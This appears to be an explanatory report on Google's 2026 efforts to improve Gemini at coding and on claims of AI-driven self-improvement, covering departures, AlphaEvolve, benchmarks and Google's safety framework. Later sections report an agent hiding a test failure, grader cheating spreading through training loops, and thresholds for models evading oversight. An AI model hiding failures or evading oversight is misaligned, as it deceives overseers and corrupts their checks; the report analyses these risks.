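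Jumper announced that Friday that he was leaving after nearly nine years (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, Reuters). He won the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but Bloomberg had reported in April that he was working on AI coding. TechDefused's *Google loses a second AI star in a week* also describes him as part of Google's "coding development team", though it is a weak source and the phrase may not refer to the strike team.

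Bloomberg reported on June 24 that Adler and Pritzel planned to leave Google for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Adler had worked on Google's AI coding effort. *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* (McCann, 2026) reports that Pritzel had worked on pretraining. Like Jumper, both men had worked on AlphaFold, which may help explain why all three chose Anthropic.

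No outlet reported that any of the four were on the strike team, and its leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, stayed. But Adler and Jumper probably knew which ideas for improving Gemini's coding had failed, and that experience is useful to a competitor even if they shared nothing confidential. Pritzel's exit also came at a bad time, because Google announced only four weeks later that it had begun pretraining Gemini 4.

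### Why people left

Jumper's announcement, as Singh quotes it, gives no reason for his departure, and the other three men's reasons aren't known either. Most coverage pointed to money. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* says one likely reason is the stock that Anthropic and OpenAI could offer before going public, and an employee told Nolan that there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs".

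Google's April investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, and November's offering price valued it at more than $1 trillion. Stock granted at the April valuation would have roughly tripled in value in seven months, before dilution from new shares. Alphabet could offer a researcher more stock, but the company was already far too large for anyone to expect that kind of growth.

People who joined Anthropic in June may have received their stock at a higher price, and they also took a risk. On June 2, Fortune's *Anthropic IPO no longer just a rumor* (2026) warned that the company might go public that summer, that fall or never.

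The stock offerings can't fully explain the departures, because researchers were already moving from DeepMind to Anthropic before the offerings were close. The Decoder cites an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic eleven times as often as the reverse. SignalFire had published much the same ratio in 2025. Some of the imbalance is to be expected when a young company is hiring quickly, but it also fits with what employees said about wanting to work at the front of the field.

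Employees also described exhaustion. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant crunch time usually leads to burnout. Brin had called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity in his February 2025 memo. By the summer of 2026, the Gemini staff had been trying to catch up with one rival or another for most of three years, far longer than the few weeks before a deadline for which that may be true.

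Others left over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June and said the deal was the trigger. No public evidence connects the deal to the four departures in the table.

Google disputed that it had a retention problem. It told Axios that its attrition rate for AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). Google could still have suffered a serious loss, because an attrition rate counts a new hire and a co-lead of Gemini equally, and four departures barely change it in a lab with thousands of employees. One of Nolan's engineers said Google was paying some staff large retention bonuses, which suggests that its managers were worried.

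### The strike team's new task

Around the start of July, The Information reported that Google was reorganizing the strike team. People familiar with the reorganization said the team would now change how Google trained its models so that they would be better at coding and at other work such as making presentations. The team had begun as a short-term group, and Google also gave it a formal structure.

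The wider scope followed what competitors were doing. Anthropic had built Cowork, a tool that organizes files and drafts documents for people who don't program, on the technology behind Claude Code. If the same agent can do both jobs, improving it for programmers also does much of the work needed to improve it for office workers. Office work was also one of Gemini's weak points, as its large deficit on GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, had shown in February.

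The new approach to training probably involved midtraining, the stage in which a model learns from a smaller, selected set of data before post-training begins. This is an inference from the task and the people involved. Full pretraining runs happen too rarely to be the main method for a team in a hurry, and a team trying to improve agents would have been working on post-training from the start. Borgeaud's background in choosing pretraining data also suits midtraining.

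Presentations strengthen the case for midtraining because they are harder to grade automatically than code. A computer can run a program's tests, but it can't easily check whether slides make a convincing argument to a particular audience. Reinforcement learning on such work needs human graders or another model as a judge, and the trained model may learn to make attractive slides with little content because they score well. In midtraining, the model can learn without a grader from records of people or agents producing good presentations, provided that someone selects the records carefully.

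### Why weak starting ability limits reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so it needs some successes to begin with. If a trainer gives the model 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

| Chance of success per attempt | Tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts | Average attempts needed for one success |
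|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 5% | 56% | 20 |

At a 0.1% chance of success, the model learns nothing from more than 98 tasks in 100. If an attempt takes three hours, the trainer needs about 3,000 hours of agent time for each success. Midtraining that raised the chance of success only to 5% would cut that time to 60 hours. The improvement would hardly show on a benchmark, but it would make the next stage of training practical.

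The Nvidia experiment by Singhal and colleagues gives this some support, because the benefit of midtraining on agents' records survived the fine-tuning that followed.

Researchers disagree about how strict the limit is. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Training mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, and made some rarer solutions less likely.

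*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found instead that reinforcement learning can add new abilities, at least with enough training. A small model trained for much longer than usual on a wide range of problems learned to solve some that the original model failed on no matter how many times it tried. Training for that long takes a lot of computing power, and Google's researchers were waiting in line for computers.

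These results may be compatible. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models on artificial problems whose difficulty they could control. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, and much less when they were too easy or too hard. With the same amount of computing, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone. None of these experiments used coding jobs that run for hundreds of steps, where a first success should be harder to find.

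If Google did turn to midtraining, its leaders probably thought Gemini failed too often on long jobs for post-training alone to fix the problem. The later Flash models partly support this. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, solved about half of the tasks on DeepSWE, and its successor scored almost 17 points higher three weeks later, apparently because of post-training. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, 3.6 Flash solved about 4 of 74 tasks and the successor about 11. That gain is smaller in points, as one would expect if a model learns little from tasks it always fails, but the successor still solved nearly three times as many tasks, so post-training must have helped there too.

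A change in midtraining would also have taken time to reach customers, because the team had to collect and filter the data, train on it, repeat the post-training and test the result. One of Bloomberg's sources described a disappointing late-June update to Gemini's training data, which came at about the time The Information reported the reorganization. If that update was the team's first attempt, it didn't work well enough to save Gemini 3.5 Pro.

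### The changes of August 5

Pichai and Hassabis then announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind, in messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, but nobody took over the title of chief executive.

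Kavukcuoglu now oversaw Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. The people who train the model now had the same boss as many of those who hear from its users, which could help with coding if Kilpatrick was right that a good coding model depends on a product with demanding users. Google Cloud, however, kept its own coding products.

The same messages announced that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another celebrated Google engineer, were founding a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google said it would be a founding investor. The company appears to be called Discovery Loop, a keyword on Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026).

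Oriol Vinyals also left, though neither message mentions him. He and Dean had been Gemini's original technical co-leads, and Cai reported that they quit to found a startup together. Shazeer was at OpenAI, so Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini co-lead still at Google, seven weeks after the first of the others announced his exit. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the announcement.

Most of DeepMind's staff learned of the changes along with the public. At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told them that daily work would stay the same, according to three of Cai's sources. Two sources said the leaders also told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

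The promotion mostly formalized an existing arrangement for Gemini. Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing its development for more than a year, and Hassabis had passed much of its management to deputies soon after the project began in 2023. But a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would now have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. He could, for example, move researchers from other projects to coding without first persuading Hassabis.

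### The move to California

Google was also gathering Gemini's leaders in California. Borgeaud had moved there from Britain, according to a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times reprinted as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Kavukcuoglu had moved there too, in 2025 according to Cai and in 2026 according to Bloomberg. His desk was next to Brin's, according to a Financial Times report that 鲍 summarized in the Wallstreetcn article *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*.

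The reason was partly practical. Google had merged its California and London labs in 2023, but their researchers stayed on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. London is eight hours ahead of California, so a team that needs an answer from the other office often loses a day. In July, the Advisor Perspectives opinion column *Google's power struggles killing AI mojo* (2026) said that tensions between the two offices were still acute.

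At an event in June, Brin had said that he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, sometimes disruptively, but that "Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff". This is the clearest public description of Brin's role in Gemini that year, and it fits the April reports that Borgeaud, not Brin, ran the strike team.

### Was it about winning, independence or morale?

Pichai presented the changes as a way to move faster. Seven people familiar with Gemini's development similarly told Cai that Google wanted the best model and was reorganizing its staff to get it. One of them said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, who had a reputation in other parts of Google for understanding commercial needs. Google also had a lot of money at stake, because it planned to spend up to $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and Alphabet's free cash flow had just turned negative.

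Hassabis said the move was his own decision, so that he could concentrate on science and the arrival of AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been giving up his daily duties for a year, which supports his account. The Financial Times' sources, as 鲍 summarizes them, said Google's executives were increasingly frustrated that he paid too little attention to the AI business's commercial needs. A person close to Google denied there was tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the first release of Gemini. A gradual handover could have suited both Hassabis and the executives, so the accounts may differ mainly in who wanted it more.

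Kavukcuoglu's promotion is a questionable remedy for Gemini's problems, because he had overseen the model during the year it fell behind in coding. Google might reply that he had lacked the authority to put enough people and chips on the problem. That is plausible, since Cai's sources described disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. After August, Gemini had fewer leaders who might disagree, but Google had also lost the knowledge of those who left.

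Chips may have been the main practical question. Senior leaders at Google Cloud expected the appointment to ease their conflict with DeepMind over TPUs, according to another of Cai's sources. That might not help the strike team, because a leader more attentive to commercial needs could settle the conflict by giving more chips to paying customers, leaving fewer for experiments.

Many at DeepMind worried more about its independence. Google had been reducing the lab's autonomy since buying it in 2014, and three engineers told Nolan that losing Hassabis as chief executive without a replacement meant Google was absorbing the lab further. One called it a "small step" in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The claim about California is hard to accept, because Gemini's remaining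 co-lead and the head of its coding team had both just moved there.

The promise of research autonomy is harder to judge. Three sources told Cai that some of the staff who reported to the departing leaders had unusual freedom to pursue research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately explain what would happen to their projects. Moving those people to Gemini might well speed up its progress in coding, but if their projects were canceled, Google would lose any discoveries the work would have led to. That loss would come later and be difficult to see, because nobody can know what those discoveries would have been. Google has reason to take it seriously, since both the transformer and AlphaFold came from research with no certain commercial use.

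Low morale is the weakest of the three explanations for Google's trouble with coding. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that it was contributing to the model delays, and exhausted people work more slowly. But the neglect of coding came first. One of Nolan's engineers dated it to the summer of 2025, well before the Pentagon deal, and a DeepMind employee who worked on training told Axios that Google had put defending search first. Some of Axios' sources also attributed the burnout to feeling a step behind, so low morale was at least partly a result of Google's position, although it could have slowed the recovery.

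The push for a better model is the main explanation for the promotion, the move to California and the pressure on researchers to concentrate on Gemini. The loss of independence was largely a consequence of that push. One of Nolan's engineers said that a huge reorganization, with a new division of computing power and priorities, was Google's usual response when something was significantly underperforming.

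### The team after August

In its report on the move to California, Bloomberg called Borgeaud the head of a key AI coding effort, so he was still in charge in early August, four months after the strike team's existence became known. The team's size, its members after the reorganization and its part in the later Gemini models are not publicly known. When Google described the Flash releases in August and September, it credited developer feedback and new training methods but did not name a team.

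Kavukcuoglu was still running DeepMind in late November, when The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) described an interview with him. In August, one of Cai's sources said Brin was directing resources toward AI that can improve itself.

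## AI that helps to build AI, from Brin's goal to Google's results

Cai describes recursive self-improvement, the area into which Brin was steering resources, as the point at which AI can improve without human intervention. The public account of Brin's reasoning comes from coverage of the April memo. The Decoder reports that he told employees better coding was a step toward AI that improves itself. TechRadar quotes a fuller argument from The Information, that a strong coding agent combined with AI that does mathematics and runs experiments might take over much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. The Information called the end point "AI takeoff". That phrase and the fuller argument may be the reporters' wording rather than Brin's.

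The three abilities cover most of a researcher's working day. Suppose a researcher suspects that Gemini forgets early instructions because its training data contains too few long jobs. To test this, the researcher has to calculate how much new data would produce a measurable effect, write the code that prepares the data and trains a small model, run the trial, and read the results. An agent with all three abilities could do all of this. But someone still has to suspect the training data rather than one of many other possible causes, and the argument doesn't cover that step.

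### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who talk about AI building AI may mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it | Google's best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up engineers | The same job takes less time with AI than without it | A randomized trial in which a task took about 21% less time |
| AI carries out steps of research | An agent finds improvements that specialists would otherwise have had to find | AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training |
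| Each model speeds up work on the next | A newer model shortens development by more than an older one did | A statement about Gemini 3.8 Flash, without measurements |

There is decent evidence that AI speeds up engineers, though the trial tested only one task, with tools from 2024. Writing code is only part of developing a model, so a company could have much faster engineers for years without any self-improvement. A "takeoff" would depend on each model helping to build a better one, and Google has published the least about that claim.

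### How AlphaEvolve works

Google's best-documented case of AI doing research on AI is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It searches for better programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a scoring function that a computer can run. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database, along with their scores, and puts them into a prompt.
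2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The system runs each new program and scores it, with cheap tests first so that bad programs fail early.
4. It adds the promising programs to the database, where they can become the starting point for later proposals.

The database keeps a variety of good programs, not just the best one. Otherwise the search could get stuck improving a mediocre design and miss one that starts out worse but ends up better.

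AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to Gemini by speeding up matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's computing. Chips do large multiplications in smaller blocks, and the best way to divide them depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for dividing them that made the affected code run 23% faster on average than it did with the rule Google's experts had written. The new rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Google said the work took days instead of the weeks or months engineers would have needed.

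Amdahl's law relates the two percentages. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1%, the code must have accounted for only about 5% of the run, so no speedup of that code could have shortened training by more than about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule that Borg uses to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. The new rule packs jobs together to waste less capacity, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By the time of the announcement, Google had been using it for more than a year. The system also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit design for a future TPU. Google's engineers checked the change, but according to their white paper, other design software had independently caught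 the same inefficiency.

These were real steps in AI research and engineering, and in the matrix multiplication work a Gemini model helped shorten Gemini's own training. But people chose each problem and wrote each scoring function. The white paper called the gains moderate and said the feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by one day. Ten such savings in a row would shorten it by less than ten days, and they would get harder to find.

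AlphaEvolve also works best where its attempts can be scored quickly. A computer can time a piece of matrix code in seconds, so the system can try thousands of versions. But to learn whether a new mixture of pretraining data makes a better model, it would have to train a model on each mixture.

### From AlphaEvolve to loops that train models

Google's later claims moved closer to the training of models. In May 2026, according to Shao, Google described a "self-improvement loop" in which two agents built and played a game. This loop improved the game rather than the model. In August, Google described a loop of three agents that helped to train a robotics model. Neither example showed that a Gemini model had improved its own successor.

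Google also cited a test of machine-learning engineering when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. 9to5Google reported that the model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, compared with 49.7% for 3.5 Flash. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given set of data. An agent has to prepare the data, choose a method, train a model and submit predictions. The usual score is the share of contests in which the agent would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants. The best agent in OpenAI's original tests scored 16.9%.

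The 14-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash amounts to about 11 more medals if Google used all 75 contests. With one attempt per contest, chance alone would move the difference between two such scores by about 8 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Kaggle contests are also public, so a model's training data may include discussions of winning methods.

A high score on MLE-Bench shows that an agent can do the middle of a research project, after the contest's organizers have chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to measure success. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, comes somewhat closer to a lab's work, with seven open-ended tasks such as making a training program run faster or predicting how a model's performance changes with its size. METR also had human experts do the tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as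 the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The models tested are long out of date, so the scores no longer describe what agents can do. But the test shows that the time limit matters, because agents got quick results while people went on learning from their failed attempts. Long research projects depend on that kind of learning, and so do the long coding jobs that Google formed the strike team to work on.

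### What Google said about Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google made its most direct claim so far in the September 2 launch post for Gemini 3.8 Flash and its cybersecurity version. It wrote that long-running loops of AI agents had "further accelerated" both models and were "designed to recursively evaluate and refine" them. Google DeepMind researcher Shunyu Yao was bolder in an X post quoted by Shao, calling the model "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

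Google's sentence leaves a lot open. "Accelerated" could mean that the models were finished sooner or that they became more capable. "Designed to" describes what the loops were for, not what they achieved. "Refine" could refer to several quite different methods:

- Agents find tasks on which the model fails, write similar ones, and add them to its reinforcement learning.
- Agents grade the model's attempts and choose which ones it should learn from.
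- Agents change the training program or its settings, run a small trial and keep the changes that help, much as AlphaEvolve does with code.

The first two methods could be modest extensions of ordinary post-training. The third would be much closer to what Brin wanted, because the agents would be doing the researchers' experiments. Google did not disclose which method it used, which model ran the agents, how much computing power they used, or how often people stepped in. It also did not say how much of the improvement came from the loops and how much from the cybersecurity training.

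The model card for 3.8 Flash doesn't mention the loops, so it doesn't settle the question. Google DeepMind wrote there that the model is based on 3.7 Flash, and referred readers to the older model's card for the training data and software.

According to Shao, Google has also pointed to the pace of its Flash releases as a sign of progress in self-improvement. The gaps between releases shrank from 63 days to 23 and then to 20. This is consistent with each model helping to build the next, but there are simpler explanations. Several teams were working in parallel on a model that takes few resources to modify, and Google could have released the same total improvement in two steps instead of three. Google also chooses its release dates, so neither the shorter gaps nor the missing Gemini 3.5 Pro is strong evidence about self-improvement.

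A controlled comparison would be far better evidence. Google could make two copies of Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same number of chips and researchers for each. Only one team would use the agent loops. If its copy did clearly better on tests that neither team had used during development, that would show the loops helped.

Even that wouldn't show that each generation speeds up the next. To test that, Google would need to run the loops several times from the same starting model, using 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in turn as the agents. If the newer agents produced larger improvements with the same chips and the same amount of human help, that would show that better models make better researchers. The starting model would have to stay the same because the later agents would otherwise have a harder job. A model that already solves 74% of a test's tasks has fewer easy improvements left than one that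 solves 37%. An outside group with access to the training records could check such a comparison, as METR did for a different question at Anthropic.

Until Google publishes something like this, the safest reading is that agents did some useful work in training 3.8 Flash. That would be an advance on AlphaEvolve's 2025 results, which made Gemini cheaper to train but didn't improve the model itself.

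### The case for acceleration

Most arguments for a takeoff rest on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the loop speeds up only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research and the amount it does grows in step with the software's efficiency, each doubling of total research effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps getting faster. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 15% more time, and progress slows even though AI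 never stops improving. Eth and Davidson concluded from past gains in software efficiency that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Others at Google take the idea behind Brin's goal seriously. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) considered it plausible that automated research would start a runaway feedback loop.

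The evidence from other labs became stronger in 2026. METR tentatively credited AI with most of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, though the estimate was uncertain. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. All its authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a large amount. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at no more than 50%. The authors put the chance that AI would outdo top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

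Those forecasts rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it concerns actual research. But it covers only that lab over a short period, and a single doubling of research speed doesn't show that the speed will keep doubling. The estimate also can't be applied to Google, whose models and tools were behind Anthropic's for much of the year.

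### Chips, slow experiments and the choice of what to try

Eth and Davidson's formula leaves out computing power, which Google's researchers were waiting in line for. Suppose a lab has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and one in ten works. If AI agents start proposing 1,000 equally good ideas a month, the lab still tests 100 and finds ten improvements. The extra ideas help only if the agents can also tell which ones are promising. If one in five of the ideas they choose works, the lab finds 20 improvements a month, which is twice the progress from ten times as many ideas.

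Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers' labor can make up for a shortage of chips. In one version of their model, computing and labor were substitutes, so a lab with more researchers could manage with fewer chips. In the other, which took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they were complements, and extra researchers achieved little without extra chips. The study covers too few companies to settle which version is right. The answer depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in a large model.

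Google's Flash releases fit both versions. Experiments that needed little computing power improved Flash quickly, but took much longer to produce a Pro model that Google thought worth releasing. AlphaEvolve's savings help with the shortage, but they recover only 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, while demand for its models rises by more than a third in a quarter.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. A large pretraining run lasts for months, and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for the result. A lab can avoid some of the wait by running more small trials, as Brin recommended in 2025. But it can answer a few questions, such as whether a new design remains stable through a very long run, only by doing the run. Google's engineers found this out with Gemini for Google, whose training stalled almost halfway through.

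The choice of what to work on may be an even harder limit. According to a DeepMind engineer's account of the summer of 2025, Google fell behind in coding because it was concentrating on search and chat. Faster research agents would have given Google a better chatbot sooner, but they would not have stopped it from falling behind in coding. An agent might one day be good at choosing what to work on, but AlphaEvolve and MLE-Bench both start with a problem someone has already chosen, so neither is evidence that it can.

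A large acceleration is still possible despite these limits, because AI can design more efficient experiments, stop bad ones early and find ways to train with fewer chips. But the limits will probably make the first results uneven, with quick gains where a computer can score a short experiment and slower gains elsewhere. Google's results through September fit that pattern, with 3.8 Flash doing very well on repairs to existing code and poorly on the more varied tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

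### Google's thresholds for automated research

On April 17, 2026, three days before The Information reported the strike team, Google published version 3.1 of its safety rules for advanced models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. The new version added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier. Three levels concern automated AI research or a model that escapes human control:

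| Level | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | It understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out serious damage to human control | Judged case by case |
| Research acceleration, level 1 (critical) | Google has used it in AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
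| Research automation, level 1 (critical) | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Level 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND and describe protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The stricter level 4 applies to an automated researcher because a thief with enough computers could use it to quickly build something much more powerful. Google recommends less protection for a model that only speeds up research, partly because it expects most of the speedup to come from the surrounding systems rather than the weights alone.

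For each critical level, Google sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to give early warning. If a model crosses that threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve the model before Google releases it or uses it internally for high-risk purposes.

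The rule about internal use matters because self-improvement would happen inside Google first. A framework limited to public releases would not cover a model that spent six months rewriting Gemini's training code before any customer saw it. However, Google requires these deployment safeguards only for releases and high-risk internal uses, "not further development", so it could keep training a model that had reached a critical level. If the model itself did the training work, the internal-use rule should apply, provided that Google classed the work as high-risk.

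The acceleration level is also hard to apply. Its definition gives no figure for "substantially", so a doubling of the pace of research might or might not count. The definition also refers to progress that has already sped up, so Google can be certain that a model has reached the level only afterward. The alert threshold is supposed to make up for this. Google has an advantage over outside evaluators because it can use its own records of how fast its research is going, as well as test scores.

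The automation level, by contrast, is clear but very demanding. A model could do 90% of the work of every research team at Google and still not reach it, although the company would by then be very different.

### What Google found

Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash against the April framework and found that it reached none of the tracked or critical levels. Google relied on that result for 3.8 Flash. In the model card, Google DeepMind wrote that 3.8 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers, and so was unlikely to reach any level either. The earlier 3.5 and 3.6 Flash models, on which Google built 3.7, were weaker and presumably didn't reach any level.

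Those areas include AI research, so the finding seems to conflict with Yao's "giant leap". Both could be true if Google automated more of the process that produced 3.8 Flash but the model itself isn't much better at research than 3.7. In that case, the release isn't evidence that each generation speeds up the next.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October for Google's next major model, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development across the whole process, from an idea to a finished model. It did find that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. About six weeks earlier, Google had said that agent loops had helped refine 3.8 Flash. The report supported the claim that AI carries out steps of research, but not that it was making the whole process much faster.

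Google has a reason to sound bold in a launch post, which is meant to impress customers and recruits, and cautious in a safety report, where a finding of significant acceleration could oblige it to adopt expensive precautions. The safety finding still deserves more weight, because it answers a defined question and agrees with the uneven results that outsiders could see.

Google's safeguards against a model that works against its overseers include limits on the tools it can use, monitoring of its actions, audits, and training meant to give it acceptable goals. For high-risk work inside the company, the framework mentions reading the model's written reasoning as a possible extra check. The Gemini 4 report also covers outside safety testing, an assessment of whether the model cheats on tasks or exceeds its instructions, and monitoring and prevention under the heading "AI control".

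Cheating is especially dangerous in a loop that trains models. When FlowAgent hid a test failure instead of fixing it, an engineer could reject the repair. But if an agent that grades training examples accepts such tricks, the next model learns to use them and may accept them more readily when it grades. People would have to check samples of the grading in every round, which would slow the loop down.

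### The argument about racing

Shao explains that safety experts' greatest fear about self-improvement is that AI would become far more capable than people before anyone could understand or correct it. *AI 2027* is a fictional version of this, in which a lab finds signs that its automated researcher has goals of its own. The lab's leaders continue anyway because a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. Brin conveys similar pressure in his memo, where he refers to a "final sprint" and demands that Google catch up urgently.

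Secrecy is a separate concern. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies could use their most capable systems internally to speed up AI research while the public and governments knew little about it. Google keeps the strongest coding models used by its own engineers confidential, for understandable commercial reasons, and outsiders know about the agent loops only from a sentence in a launch post.

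Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which critics said broke promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit, according to Fortune (2025). When Google later published a short report, a spokesperson said a fuller one would appear "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, warned that modified versions of a model might then get no separate evaluation, even though they can behave quite differently from the original (Fortune, 2025).

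Google did better than that in 2026, when it ran a full assessment on 3.7 Flash, a later version within the Gemini 3 family. But three weeks later it relied on a comparison with the older model to cover 3.8 Flash. Google's framework allows this, and it is reasonable when little has changed. It becomes riskier as releases speed up, because many small changes can add up to a large one without any single change seeming to need a new assessment. In Google's automated tests in languages other than English, 3.8 Flash broke content-safety rules more often than 3.7 Flash, by 5.4 percentage points. Google's reviewers judged that nearly all the declines in its safety tests were false alarms or not serious.

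One defense of the race is that restraint by a single company achieves little. In its framework, Google DeepMind makes the related point that some precautions protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. This is true of precautions against the theft of model weights, since a thief can target the least protected lab. The argument is weaker as a defense of moving fast, because every company in the race can use it, and each new competitor makes it more convincing to the others.

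Another defense is that the same abilities make AI safer. Shah and colleagues argued that if AI speeds up research, safety researchers will need AI's help to keep up. Google says there are already practical benefits, as its Chrome security team found that the cybersecurity version of 3.8 Flash produced 2.6 times as many correct repairs for security flaws as the best commercial models. But a browser repair can be tested in minutes, and nobody has an equally good test for whether a more capable model has acceptable goals. If AI research speeds up most where results are easy to score, capabilities could improve faster than the methods for checking them.

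Governments might not learn in time that Google's research has begun to accelerate. Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That wording doesn't commit the company to tell anyone about the acceleration as long as Google judges that it has the risk under control.

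## Gemini 4 and Google's standing in coding, September to December 2026

Google announced in July that it was pretraining Gemini 4. That month, Pichai said the next frontier would need much larger base models, meaning models as they come out of pretraining, and named coding as a target. A stronger base should help most with long tasks, where Gemini had succeeded too rarely to give reinforcement learning much to build on.

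By then, some outsiders doubted that Google would lead again. In *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, published by Semafor in early August, Albergotti (2026) wrote that Google's best models were six months behind in coding and might never lead again, but that this probably didn't matter. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". That forecast proved wrong in October, at least on one widely used index.

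### Four models in seven weeks

Google released four Gemini 4 models between September 30 and November 18.

| Model | Announced | General release | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | September 30 | October | $4 / $20, half price until November 30 | Google's first Gemini 4 flagship |
| Carbon | October 28 | November 10 | $4 / $20, half price until November 30 | Long jobs and cybersecurity |
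| Hydrogen | November 12 | November 12 | $1.50, probably for input | Fast, everyday coding |
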